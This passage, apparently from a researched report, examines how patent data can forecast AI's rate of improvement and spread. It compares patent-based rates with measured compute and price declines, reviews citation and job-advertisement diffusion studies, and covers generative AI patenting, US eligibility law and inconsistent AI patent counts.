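Singh and colleagues named only the 50 largest, 20 fastest-improving and 20 slowest-improving domains, and none of them is called machine learning. Of the two closest, one combines image analysis with digital watermarking and has 41,081 patents and a predicted improvement rate of 42.1%. The other has 123 patents that belong both to a US class for documents and user interfaces and to G06N, the international class that includes neural networks. Its predicted rate is 182.3%, but the researchers described it as methods for presenting information on the web, so it is a poor sample of machine learning.

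The US system also had a class for artificial intelligence, number 706. No domain built on it was among the 20 fastest, so any such domain must have a predicted rate below 142.1%, the lowest rate in that group. The predictions for technology related to AI therefore range from 42% to 182%. Over five years, the lower rate would multiply performance by 8 and the higher one by about 9,000.

For comparison with these predictions, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Prices have fallen faster. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens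 (pieces of text) between November 2022 and October 2024. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimated that prices for a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the level.

Converting these figures to the MIT group's formula puts them on the same scale as the predictions.

| Measure | Improvement rate *k* |
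|---|---|
| Predicted: image analysis and watermarking | 42% |
| Predicted: any domain built on the US class for AI | Below 142% |
| Predicted: web presentation methods with AI patents | 182% |
| Measured: computing power needed by language models | 104% (range 59% to 166%) |
| Measured: price of GPT-3.5's level of performance | About 295% |
| Measured: prices across tasks and levels | 220% to 680% |

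Someone who read these patent-based predictions in 2015 would have correctly expected AI-related computing to improve much faster than the average technology. The predictions were of little use for estimating the size of the gain. The measured rate for algorithms falls between the predictions, but they are so far apart that most plausible rates would too. Prices fell faster than the method predicted for almost any domain.

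### Why the comparison is loose

Part of the mismatch in prices arises because the patent method estimates one domain at a time, while a language model depends on chips, memory, networks and algorithms. When several technologies improve together, their rates add up. If chips improve by 40% a year and algorithms by 104%, the cost of a fixed result improves by 144%. Competition between AI companies also lowers prices without any technical progress.

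The boundaries of a domain also affect its rate. Singh and colleagues recalculated all the rates, allowing a patent to belong to more than one domain. The average barely moved, but one domain's rate changed by 76 percentage points. They conclude that their handling of duplicates makes no large difference, which is true of the averages but not of every domain. They also dropped roughly 11,000 overlaps with fewer than 100 patents, the group where a new branch of AI would start out, and acknowledge that these may contain important emerging technologies.

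Applying the method to narrower domains might help. *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network* does this for branches of AI and identifies rule-based machine learning, multi-task learning, meta-learning (in which a system learns how to learn) and knowledge representation as important for future progress. Multi-task learning fits later developments reasonably well, since one language model now does many kinds of work. Rule-based learning fits poorly, because language models learn from vast amounts of text instead of working from explicit rules. Patents also don't cover methods that leading AI companies keep secret.

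The assumption of a constant rate is harder to defend for AI than for solar panels. Long records for many technologies fluctuate around a steady exponential trend, but such records require people to measure the same thing for decades. AI researchers have no equivalent of watts per dollar. They compare models on tests, and drop a test once models score close to the maximum. The cost of reaching GPT-3.5's level of performance shows how much cheaper an old ability has become, but it leaves out what newer models can do that older models couldn't at any price. Those new abilities may matter more for jobs.

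These rates suggest that Liu and colleagues' assumption about AI was cautious. Their price decline of 14% a year corresponds to a *k* of 15%, below the average for all 1,757 domains. Over ten years, it would reduce a price to about 22% of its starting level, while the 42% rate for image analysis would reduce it to about 1.5%. However, a firm that automates a task pays for integration, checking and reorganizing the work as well as for tokens, and no patent-based rate covers those other costs.

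## Measuring how fast techniques spread

A technology can improve quickly and still take decades to reach most of its potential users, as the automatic telephone exchange did. Researchers have used patents to measure this spread in two ways. Some track how long later patents keep citing earlier ones to estimate how fast a technique reaches other inventors. Others take the names of new technologies from patents and search for them in company earnings calls and job advertisements, which reflect workplace use more closely.

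### How citations rise and fade

Jaffe and Trajtenberg (1996), in *Flows of Knowledge from Universities and Federal Labs*, modeled citations as the result of two opposing processes. Knowledge of an invention spreads, so more inventors are able to build on it. The invention also ages, so fewer of them have a reason to. They adapted a formula from Caballero and Jaffe (1993):

*p* = *α* × e^(−*β₁L*) × (1 − e^(−*β₂L*))

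*L* is the lag, the number of years between the grants of the two patents, and *p* is the chance that one particular later patent cites one particular earlier patent. The other symbols are:

- *β₂*, the rate of diffusion. The term in brackets starts at zero and grows as knowledge spreads.
- *β₁*, the rate of obsolescence. The higher it is, the faster inventors stop citing the patent.
- *α*, the overall intensity of citation compared with a baseline group. An *α* of 2 doubles the chance at every lag.

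Jaffe and Trajtenberg fitted the formula to the citations that about 480,000 patents made between 1977 and 1993. The cited patents belonged to American companies, universities and the federal government. They estimated *β₁* at 0.213 and *β₂* at 0.00000386. With these values, the chance of a citation for the baseline group is 3.1 in a million one year after grant, 6.7 after five years, 4.6 after ten and 1.1 after twenty. The chances are small because each patent could cite any of millions of others. If the patent office granted 100,000 patents in the fifth year, the formula would predict 0.67 citations from them to a given patent.

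Citations peak at a lag of about 1/*β₁*, or just under five years. If the number of new patents stayed the same each year, half of all citations would arrive within eight years of the grant and about 13% within three. *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data* (Hall and Trajtenberg, 2004) uses later data and estimates a somewhat faster pace, with more than half of citations arriving within six years of the application.

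Jaffe and Trajtenberg's estimates measure how fast inventors stop citing old work better than how fast they learn of new work. The diffusion rate, *β₂*, is so small that the term in brackets is almost exactly *β₂* × *L* for any lag in the data. In the model, knowledge therefore spreads in a straight line and never finishes spreading, and the timing of the peak depends on obsolescence alone. Doubling *β₂* also has nearly the same effect as doubling *α*, so Jaffe and Trajtenberg could not estimate separate diffusion rates for different groups.

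They did let obsolescence vary by technical field. The peak lags below follow from their estimates, and the last three columns compare each field with the "all other" group.

| Field of the cited patent | Peak lag | Chance of citation after 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics, optics and nuclear | 3.9 years | 1.89 | 1.13 | 0.64 |
| Chemicals, except drugs | 4.4 years | 1.27 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
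| Mechanical | 4.8 years | 1.11 | 1.01 | 0.91 |
| All other | 5.1 years | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Drugs and medical | 5.4 years | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.71 |

Inventors in electronics, the closest of these fields to AI, build on new work quickly and drop it quickly. Jaffe and Trajtenberg suggest that drug patents keep their influence longer because testing and regulatory approval delay the inventions that follow.

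National borders also slow the spread. European inventors were 56% less likely than American ones to cite an American patent one year after it was granted, and still 35% less likely after twenty years. Over the same period, the gap shrank from 42% to 20% for Canadian inventors and stayed at 56% for Japanese inventors.

### Whether a technique reaches many fields

Economists call a technology general-purpose if many industries use it, it keeps improving for a long time, and its users have to make other investments to get the full benefit. Steam engines and electric dynamos are the standard examples. (The usual abbreviation, GPT, is unrelated to the name of OpenAI's models.) A general-purpose technology affects far more jobs than a specialized one, so forecasters want to recognize it early.

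The generality index measures how widely a patent's citations are spread among technical fields:

*G* = 1 − Σ*s*²

*s* is the share of the patent's forward citations that come from a given field. If four of a patent's ten citations come from data processing, three from medical devices, two from vehicles and one from farming, its score is 1 − (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.70. If nine come from data processing and one from farming, its score is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18.

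The index is biased downward for patents with few citations. A patent with only two citations cannot score above 0.5, however widely useful it is. Hall and Trajtenberg corrected for this by multiplying the score by *N*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of citations. The scores in the example become 0.78 and 0.20. The correction removes the bias, but scores for patents with few citations are still noisy, since the corrected index for a patent with two citations can only be 0 or 1.

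Hall and Trajtenberg looked for general-purpose technologies among nearly 3 million US patents from 1967 to 1999. They started with the 780 most cited and kept those in the top fifth on three measures: the patent's own generality, the generality of the patents that cite it, and the growth of its patent class over the next five years. They repeated the search with five versions of the generality index, each dividing technology or industry into fields differently. Twenty patents passed at least once, and 18 of them concerned computing and communications. Seven covered object-oriented or windows-based software, and four covered internet commerce and communication. Hall and Trajtenberg considered this "a qualified success".

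Patent measures had only qualified success in identifying general-purpose technologies. Generality alone picked out mostly chemical patents, partly because the US system divides chemistry into many classes, so citations between closely related fields look like citations between distant ones. Long citation lags, which the researchers also expected of general-purpose technologies, picked out old and slow-moving fields such as packaging. Computing came out on top once they required a fast-growing patent class, but the fastest-growing classes were mostly in computing anyway. By 2004, the importance of software and the internet was already clear without patent data.

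These patents are too old to settle whether today's AI is a general-purpose technology, and recent AI patents have had little time to be cited. If they are cited at the same rate as electronics patents, they will have received only about 18% of their eventual citations three years after grant. A generality score calculated in 2026 for a patent granted in 2023 would therefore rest on a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

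Other evidence supports calling AI a general-purpose technology. The cost of running language models has fallen fast enough to meet the condition that the technology keep improving. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that American workers use generative AI in a wide range of occupations, which is more direct evidence of breadth than citations would be. The condition that the technology lead to other investments is harder to check, because companies that reorganize their work around AI usually don't patent the changes.

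### Citations that inventors did not choose

The main objection to using citations to measure spread is that the inventor may not have learned anything from the cited patent, or even heard of it. In the United States, applicants and examiners both supply citations, and the examiner has the final decision. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (Rose, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that examiners at the European Patent Office add all of the citations to other patents. These citations therefore show what the examiner found rather than what the inventor read.

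Citations from American applicants are not much more reliable. US law imposes a "duty of candor", which requires applicants to disclose every relevant earlier document they know of. A breach can make the patent unenforceable, so attorneys have reason to cite too much. Rose and colleagues describe two studies that support this concern. In 2013, Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat found that examiners do not use the citations that applicants supply. In 2024, Tur and Pasimeni argued that the duty leads applicants to cite a great many documents, especially after someone has challenged the company's patents in court.

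Rose and colleagues also compared the text of patents with the text of the scientific papers they cite. The papers tended to be less related to the patent in countries with a duty of candor, such as the United States and Israel, as would be expected if citations were being padded. However, this test covers citations to papers, while the citation-lag model and the generality index both use citations to patents.

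Changes in patent office procedures can also look like changes in diffusion. Jaffe and Trajtenberg estimated that patents made about twice as many citations in 1989 as in 1977, other things being equal, and attributed the rise to the computerization of the patent files. Long lags between a patent and the patents that cite it appear only in the most recent citing years, when all patents make more citations, so without a correction old inventions would seem to stay useful longer than they do.

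Researchers have several partial remedies:

- They control for the year of the citing patent and the field of the cited one, as Jaffe and Trajtenberg did. This removes changes that affect everyone but does not identify which individual citations are genuine.
- They use only citations from European examiners, who have no reason to pad the list. These are good evidence that two inventions are related, though not that one led to the other.
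- They compare texts instead of citations. Rose and colleagues built an open-source language model, Pat-SPECTER, that produces comparable embeddings for patents and papers.
- They follow a technique through several kinds of record. Nelson (2009), for example, matched patents, licenses and publications on recombinant DNA.

Text comparison is not fully independent of citations. Pat-SPECTER was trained on citations, including those from European examiners, so its similarity rankings depend partly on the data it is meant to replace. Rose and colleagues also used citations to test the model, by having it rank 30 papers by similarity to a patent that cited five of them. It usually ranked a cited paper at or near the top, but the other 25 papers were random, so the test was fairly easy.

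The objection is serious for claims about who learned from whom. It matters less for the generality index, because an examiner who cites an image-recognition patent against an application for a weeding machine has found a real overlap between the two, whether or not the inventor knew of the earlier patent. Better search tools could also affect lags, changing the measured speed of diffusion even if inventors keep learning at the same pace.

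Even genuine citations take time to accumulate. Mariani and colleagues found that patents gather citations more slowly than papers do, so it takes longer to recognize an important patent than an important paper.

Papers might therefore give an earlier warning, and they usually appear first. In Rose and colleagues' data, the median cited paper came out eight years before the patent that cited it. But AI papers and patents are hard to line up. *Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis* (Bin Ramli, 2026) compared AI preprints with patents by topic and found that patent filings peaked 2.5 to 8 years before the preprints did. That order is implausible, and the paper attributes it to its sample of documents.

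### From patent phrases to job advertisements

Citations stay inside the patent system, so they provide no information about whether firms hire people to work with a technology. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, measured this by following the names of technologies from one kind of text to another. The method has four steps:

1. They took two-word phrases from the full text of about 3 million patents that US inventors applied for between 1976 and 2014. They dropped phrases that already appeared in a collection of ordinary English from before 1970, and kept those that occurred in heavily cited patents. This left 36,563 phrases.
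2. They looked up each phrase in Wikipedia. They kept it if the page had sections such as "applications" or "types", and dropped it if the page had sections such as "symptoms" or "business model". This step is meant to remove phrases like "greenhouse gases" and "performance metrics", which are new but don't name technologies.
3. They gave each technology an emergence year. This is the first year in which the phrase appears in at least 100 patents, weighted by citations, and is about to grow by at least 10% a year for five years. The result was 1,286 technologies. They also identified each one's "pioneer locations", the metropolitan areas that together produced at least half of its patents in the first ten years.
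4. They searched for the phrases in 321,373 earnings calls from 2002 to 2019, in which executives discuss results with investors, and in online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019. About 51 million advertisements mentioned at least one of the technologies.

The matching worked fairly well. When the team read 1,000 of the advertisements, 91% of the mentions were about something the new employee would do, such as entering data on a touch screen. The Wikipedia filter was rougher and agreed with human readers 73% of the time. Dropping the technologies that people judged to be mistakes barely changed the results.

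Machine learning is on the list, with an emergence date in the early 1990s and pioneer locations in New York, Seattle, San Jose and San Francisco. It was also among the technologies that executives mentioned most often. Kalyani and colleagues paid special attention to the 276 technologies with more than 100 mentions in earnings calls, which account for about 77% of the job advertisements. Silicon Valley and the corridor from Boston to Washington contain 56% of the pioneer locations for this group.

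### How long hiring stays near the inventors

To measure spread, the team first divided each area's share of the job advertisements that mention a technology by its share of all job advertisements. A city with 2% of all job advertisements and 6% of those that mention smartphones scores 3. The team then calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores across 917 areas divided by their average. It is zero when every area scores 1.

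| Measure | In the emergence year | Change per year | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation, comparing technologies of different ages | 5.58 | −0.068 | Even spread after 82 years |
| Coefficient of variation, following the same technologies over time | About 8.3 | −0.153 | Even spread after 54 years |
| Extra score of pioneer locations | 1.08 | −0.032 | Advantage gone after 34 years |
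| Workers with a college degree in the occupations advertised | 57.1% | −0.23 points | 50.2% after 30 years |

The figures of 54 and 82 years come from extending two straight lines far beyond the data. They also set a demanding standard, because even college graduates are not evenly spread (their coefficient is 2.90). On the same two lines, hiring for a new technology would become as spread out as college graduates after 35 to 39 years, which is still most of a working life.

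Less skilled jobs spread out from pioneer locations sooner. Those locations kept an advantage for about 45 years in occupations where more than 60% of workers have degrees, and for about 31 years in those where fewer than 30% do. Kalyani and colleagues also used the words near a technology's name in job advertisements to separate jobs developing or producing the technology from jobs using it. The geographic concentration of jobs using a technology fell by 3.6% a year, which halves it in about 19 years. For development and production jobs it fell by 1.4% a year, which halves it in about 50 years. The advertisements were sorted correctly only about two thirds of the time, so the true difference between the two rates may be larger.

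Skill requirements fell slowly. The 57.1% compares with 30.3% of people in the 2015 census survey, and after 30 years the jobs that mention a technology still call for far more education than average. The shift from jobs developing the technologies to jobs using them accounts for about a fifth of the decline. On-the-job training does not seem to explain any of it, since the advertisements that asked for experience with a technology were also in more educated occupations. Kalyani and colleagues inferred education from the occupation rather than from what each employer asked for, so their method would miss the change if firms began to accept less educated applicants for the same occupation.

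Technologies spread even more slowly across occupations and industries than across places. The coefficient of variation fell by about 1.8% a year across areas and 1.6% across firms, but only 0.7% across occupations. Across industries it fell by 0.4%, which is not distinguishable from zero.

Several features of the data make these speeds uncertain. The advertisements cover only ten years, so most of the evidence about the late stages of spread comes from technologies of the 1980s, and most about the early stages comes from those of the 2000s. If newer technologies spread faster, comparing the two groups would partly hide that. Employers also stop mentioning a technology once it is ordinary, as they have with electricity. If they stop first in the places and jobs where it is most common, hiring will look more concentrated than it is. The advertisements show only the jobs employers wanted to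 fill, not the jobs the technologies eliminated.

The method also depends on hindsight. A technology enters the list only if its patents went on to collect many citations, and researchers can't assign an emergence year until five more years of patents are available. The results are best read as a typical timetable for technologies that succeeded. A forecaster could apply that timetable to a new technology after separately judging that it will succeed.

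### Comparison with AI adoption

Bick and colleagues measured adoption directly in four rounds of a national survey between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers up to ten of the most important tasks that O\*NET lists for their occupation, then asked which tasks they regularly did and which of those they had used generative AI for. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow" because workers use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the workers use it.

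Generative AI reached this breadth within about three and a half years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, far too quickly for patent citations to track. A patent filed that month would have been granted around November 2025, assuming the three-year wait typical of the breakthrough patents that Kogan and colleagues studied. Millions of workers were already using the technology by then, and citations to the patent would not peak until around the end of 2029 if they accumulated at the rate for electronics.

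The timetable from job advertisements also looks too slow, at least for the spread across occupations. Part of the gap arises because an advertisement mentions a technology only when an employer wants to hire someone to work with it, whereas a worker can start using a chatbot on an ordinary computer immediately, without a new job or the employer's involvement. Widespread use in 2026 is therefore compatible with AI hiring that stays concentrated near San Francisco and Seattle for decades, as the historical pattern predicts.

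The comparison also depends on the starting date. AI spread many times faster than the technologies in the advertisements if we count from the release of ChatGPT. But machine learning emerged in patents in the early 1990s, and if we count from then, AI took more than 30 years to reach ordinary office work, which is close to the usual pace. Both starting dates are reasonable. The patents of the 1990s did lead toward today's systems, but a forecaster using them could not have told whether widespread adoption would come in the 2000s or the 2020s.

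AI has so far followed the older pattern on skills. Bick and colleagues found that adoption was highest in management and professional occupations, especially in business, finance and computing, and lowest in personal services and in tasks that require manual work or direct contact with people. The ranking of tasks by adoption stayed stable over the four rounds. Nine months is too short to detect a trend that in the past moved by a quarter of a percentage point a year, but there is no sign yet of a rapid shift toward less educated workers.

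Shallow use also occurred during the slow electrification of factories. Workers who do very similar jobs now differ widely in whether they use AI at all, and Bick and colleagues suggest that understanding who adopts AI may matter as much as which tasks it assists with. Relative to predicted exposure, they found high adoption in occupations with a lot of autonomy and low adoption in clerical work, where compliance and data privacy rules may get in the way. Citations and the words in job advertisements don't capture such obstacles.

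## Generative AI and the inventions that patents miss

Every method so far starts from patented inventions that a patent office has published. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, is a good test of how much this leaves out, because papers and products document the main steps in its development. Comparing the dates of those papers and products with the patent record shows the earliest date a patent-based index could have captured each step.

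### From the transformer to ChatGPT

Almost all of today's language models use a form of the transformer, a neural network that processes the words of a passage in parallel and calculates how relevant each word is to the others. Google researchers introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), published on June 12 of that year. Twenty days earlier, Google had filed a provisional patent application, a placeholder that secures an early filing date. The full application became public on November 29, 2018, according to the Canadian record of the invention (Google, 2023).

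The original transformer has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. OpenAI's GPT models, which first came out in June 2018, keep only the decoder. Google applied for a patent on this design too, and the US patent office published the application, *Attention-Based Decoder-Only Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Goodrich, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020), in October 2020. By then OpenAI had released GPT-3.

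According to WIPO's *Patent Landscape Report*, a study of generative AI by the UN agency for intellectual property, OpenAI does not appear to have filed any patents on its research before 2023. In 2023, RAND noted that ChatGPT had no patent.

| Step | Public in a paper or product | In published US applications | In US grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | November 2018 | By July 2020 |
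| Decoder-only transformer | June 2018 | October 2020 | After October 2020 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Not before early 2024 | Not before early 2024 |

Even on those dates, an index would probably have missed what the transformer meant for jobs. The title of Google's July 2020 patent, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), has no verb with an object, so Webb's program would have extracted nothing from it. The abstract describes generating an output sequence from an input sequence, which does not resemble the tasks of any particular occupation.

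The inventors' full description mentions many uses, including translating, transcribing speech, summarizing documents, answering questions, describing images and predicting treatments from medical records. But Webb compared job tasks with patent titles alone, and Septiandri and colleagues used only titles and abstracts. Liu and colleagues' summaries, which covered each patent's likely uses, would have had a better chance of capturing these uses. The scientific paper's abstract would also have worked better because it reports results on machine translation. A forecaster who matched papers with tasks could have linked the transformer to translators in June 2017.

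### How long an invention stays out of sight

Many studies count only granted patents, and a grant takes longer than the 18 months it usually takes for an application to be published. The USPTO's director, Squires (2026), told Congress in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* that applicants waited an average of 22.2 months for an examiner's first response in February 2026 and 27.9 months for a final outcome. Both waits had grown by 1.7 months since January 2025, which he attributed to examiners working through the oldest applications. In April 2026, 776,995 applications were waiting for a first response (USPTO, 2026).

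The final outcome can be a grant or the applicant's abandonment of the application. The USPTO's traditional average time to that outcome excludes cases in which the applicant asked for continued examination (*Patents data at a glance*), so the most contested applications take longer than the average suggests.

Suppose a company files a provisional patent application in December 2026 and the full application a year later, the latest it can file and still keep its original priority date. The patent office publishes the application in June 2028 and, at the average pace, grants the patent around April 2030. An index of published applications would count the invention 18 months after the first filing, and an index of grants would count it after 40 months. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months from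 2012 to 2023. If that continues, it would halve five times in 40 months, so the same performance would need about one thirty-second of the computing power by the time the patent was granted.

Grant dates also partly reflect applicants' legal strategy. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) puts the usual wait for a grant at three to five years, but describes OpenAI as seeking much faster treatment. Three of the patents that OpenAI applied for in early 2023 were in force by the first quarter of 2024. In Canada, by contrast, Google did not request examination of the transformer application until December 2021 and received the patent in October 2023.

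The delay also affects the figures that seem most current. WIPO counted 14,080 generative AI patent families (groups of applications for the same invention) published in 2023. Because applications are usually published 18 months after filing, inventors had filed most of these by mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed. WIPO expected ChatGPT's effect to appear from 2024 onward.

### Work that never becomes a patent

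Some inventions never reach the patent record, so forecasters can't find them all by waiting. WIPO offers two explanations for OpenAI's missing patents. The company began as a nonprofit that encouraged its researchers to publish, and it may later have chosen to protect its methods as trade secrets.

OpenAI's early influence is much easier to see in papers than in patents. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks companies' AI research, credits OpenAI with 85 highly cited articles but only 28 AI-related patent filings between 2015 and 2025. Among the tracked companies, OpenAI ranks 29th for highly cited articles and 202nd for AI-related patent filings. In WIPO's collection of generative AI research, OpenAI's 48 articles had received 11,816 citations, the 13th-highest total of any institution.

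Publishing can also serve a company's legal interests, because nobody else can patent a method that is already public. *Sequence Transduction Neural Networks With Localized Self-Attention* (Ding and Soricut, April 2019) describes a variant of the transformer in which each word attends only to words within a fixed distance. It reads much like a patent, with modules "configured to apply" a mechanism, but Ding and Soricut released it under a Creative Commons license on a site for technical disclosures, so no count of AI patents includes it.

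Secrecy suits methods that competitors cannot observe. A company that runs its model on its own servers can hide how it trained the model, and would struggle to prove that a rival had copied the method. Features that customers can see are harder to hide, so patents are more useful for them. OpenAI's portfolio fits this pattern. The intellectual property firm PatentVest found no patents in it on model architecture, pre-training (the main stage of learning from large amounts of data) or alignment (making a model behave as intended). It did find a patent on reusing earlier input, whose claims included the 50% discount on OpenAI's price list.

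PatentVest also reports that many of OpenAI's patents use an invented phrase, "generative response engine". A search for "neural network" or "language model" would miss any patent that used only this phrase in the searched text. Google, by contrast, both published and patented the transformer. The number of patents per invention therefore varies between companies, so a company's patent count is a poor measure of its technical lead.

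Adding scientific papers to the data would fill part of the gap. WIPO counted more than 34,000 papers on generative AI in 2023, up from about 100 in 2014, while patent families grew from under 800 to 14,080. But researchers could not simply apply the same similarity cutoff to papers and patents. When Bin Ramli converted patents and preprints into embeddings, the two formed separate groups because of the patents' legal and technical phrasing.

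Rose and colleagues used a dataset that links US patents to papers on the same invention, with at least one person named on both. For those inventions, researchers could match the paper's plainer text with job tasks. The dataset leaves out inventions that have no patent, and neither papers nor patents cover what companies keep secret.

### What US law lets inventors patent

Section 101 of the US Patent Act defines what kinds of invention qualify for a patent, and the courts exclude abstract ideas. Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025) describes the two-step test that the Supreme Court applied to software in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014). A court first asks whether the claims are directed to an excluded concept, such as an abstract idea. If they are, it asks whether they add something inventive enough to make them more than the idea itself. Carrying out the idea on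 an ordinary computer is not enough.

*Recentive v. Fox* extended this to machine learning. Recentive owned patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which television stations show which programs. In April 2025 the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, ruled them invalid. Winston & Strawn's *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025) reports that the court ruled out patents that claim only "the application of generic machine learning to new data environments", without improving the machine learning itself. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) declined to hear the case that December. Brachmann's *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Supreme Court turned down two more petitions about computer-related inventions.

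This is a particular problem for estimating exposure. A patent on using standard machine learning to draw up schedules names a task that people do, so a program can match it to O\*NET, while a patent on a better way to train neural networks usually names no job. The *Recentive* rule makes the first kind of patent much harder to get than the second. It also gives attorneys a reason to describe technical improvements instead of the work the invention would do, which would make the patents that are still granted harder to match.

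The patent office has recently become more lenient than the courts. Its guidance became stricter in 2024 and looser from August 2025, according to an article in the National Law Review. The main change came from *Ex parte Desjardins*, a case about DeepMind's method for training a model on new tasks without losing its ability to do earlier ones. Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025) describes how the office's appeal board judged the claims to be an abstract "mathematical algorithm" in March 2025, then cited *Recentive* in July when it refused to reconsider. In September, a panel that included the newly appointed Squires overturned the eligibility ruling. DeepMind had filed the application more than six years earlier, in January 2019, according to Mondaq's *Ex Parte Desjardins Bolsters Patent Eligibility for AI Related Inventions*.

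In *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, USPTO deputy commissioner Kim (2025) then told examiners how to apply the decision. The patent's description must explain the improvement in enough detail for a specialist to recognize it, and the claims must include the steps that produce it. In April 2026, Squires also updated the office's advice on sworn declarations that applicants can submit as evidence of eligibility (Rogitz, 2026, *USPTO Updates Its SMED Guidance*).

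Borella and DeGroft (2026) measured the early effect in the latest edition of an annual survey. They found that the board decided 977 appeals against eligibility rejections in 2025 and upheld 84.9% of the rejections, compared with 91% in 2023. The rate fell from 88.3% in the first three quarters of 2025 to 75.4% in the last. In the technology center that examines computer software, it fell to 48.3% in the last quarter. One quarter is too little to establish a lasting change, and a court can still invalidate a patent that the office grants.

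Squires said in April 2026 that the new guidance had already brought in more applications. If AI patents increase over the next few years, some of the increase will come from easier rules, and a forecaster could mistake that part for faster invention. An index based on published applications is less sensitive to such changes than one based on grants, because most applications become public even if the examiner later rejects them. But it still leaves out inventors whom the rules discourage from applying.

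### Patents without matching use

The record also contains many patents that correspond to no product. Some are defensive patents, which companies hold mainly to deter lawsuits or to use in countersuits. Law360's *OpenAI Says It Will Only Use Its Patents 'Defensively'* reports that OpenAI has made this pledge. The patent lawyer Dina Blikshteyn, in Haynes Boone's *Blikshteyn in Bloomberg Law* (2024), called stockpiling patents a well-established strategy. Observers took OpenAI's pledge as a sign that it expected lawsuits from competitors and from firms that make money by enforcing patents.

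GreyB's *OpenAI Patents* (2026), a count by a patent analytics firm, reports that OpenAI holds 140 patents in 75 families. OpenAI filed most of them after ChatGPT became successful, so the growth in its patents followed the spread of ChatGPT instead of predicting it.

China is the largest source of doubt about the counts. For years, Chinese local governments paid companies and universities to apply for patents or refunded their fees. In 2021 the national patent office told local governments to stop subsidizing applications and to end subsidies for granted patents by 2025. Subsidies encourage people to file on minor inventions that would not be worth the usual cost, and most of the available data on generative AI comes from a period when filing incentives were unusually strong.

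WIPO's figures suggest that inventors in China sought US protection for at most about 12% of their generative AI patent families. Between 2014 and 2023, they accounted for more than 38,000 families, and inventors in the United States for about 6,300. Inventors worldwide filed about 10,700 families in the United States. If those included nearly all the American families, about 4,400 came from other countries. The 12% estimate assumes that all of these were Chinese.

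The other 88% may still be valuable, since a company that sells only in China has little reason to pay for a US patent. But the low share does mean that Chinese subsidies have limited influence on exposure scores built from US patents, and much more on worldwide counts. Counting only inventions with applications in at least two countries, as Hémous and colleagues do, removes most purely domestic filings, though it would also remove useful inventions by small firms.

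AI could also inflate the counts by making applications cheaper to write. Webb and Brookings both argued that the cost of a patent discourages frivolous filing, but that argument weakens if a language model does much of the attorney's work. So far the total has not jumped. The USPTO received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal year 2025, 2% more than the year before. Squires described a unit, set up in 2025, that deals partly with people who file large numbers of applications without paying the fees or intending to pursue them, but he did not attribute those filings to AI. Drafting tools might change the wording of patents before they change the number. If they add long lists of possible uses, for example, a program that matches patents with jobs would match each patent with more of them.

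### How many AI patents there are

The answer depends heavily on the definition of an AI patent. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) applied four methods of identifying AI patents to the same US patents, granted from 1990 to 2019.

| Method | How it identifies AI patents | Patents found | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
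| Keywords | AI terms in the text | 67,187 | Accelerating |
| WIPO | Technology codes, keywords and fields of use | 158,652 | Accelerating |
| Science citations | Citations to AI research papers | 178,004 | Slowing |
| USPTO | A machine-learning classifier | 595,047 | Slowing |

The largest count is almost nine times the smallest. Together the methods found 735,565 patents, but only 1.36% of them, or about 10,000, appeared in all four sets. The smaller sets include patents that the larger ones lack. Whether AI patenting appeared to be speeding up also depended on the method, which matters to anyone who extrapolates the trend. Hötte and colleagues did not try to judge which definition was right and recommended using several.

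Two teams that start from WIPO's method can also get different results. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) used WIPO's codes and searched patent titles for WIPO's key phrases. It found 132,000 US patents from 1976 to 2019, fewer than Hötte and colleagues found with WIPO's method over a shorter period.

Keyword lists also become outdated. The WIPO search terms in *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) include expert systems and fuzzy logic, which were prominent decades ago, and general statistical terms such as "logistic regression" and "clustering". They include "chatbot" but not "transformer" or "language model". Webb's six terms are instead too narrow, covering little beyond machine learning.

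Even an AI company's patent filings are hard to classify. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts 28 AI-related filings by OpenAI, 56% of the company's total, which implies that its method placed about 22 of roughly 50 filings outside AI.

Rankings by country and company depend on these choices too. In WIPO's count of generative AI, China had almost 70% of the patent families from 2014 to 2023 and the United States about 12%. South Korea, Japan and India came next, while the United Kingdom had 714 families and Germany 708. The leading owners were Tencent, the insurer Ping An and Baidu, all Chinese. IBM, in fifth place, was the highest-ranked US company, while Alphabet was eighth and Microsoft tenth. OpenAI was not in the top 20, and the list would have been a poor predictor of whose models people would be using in 2024.

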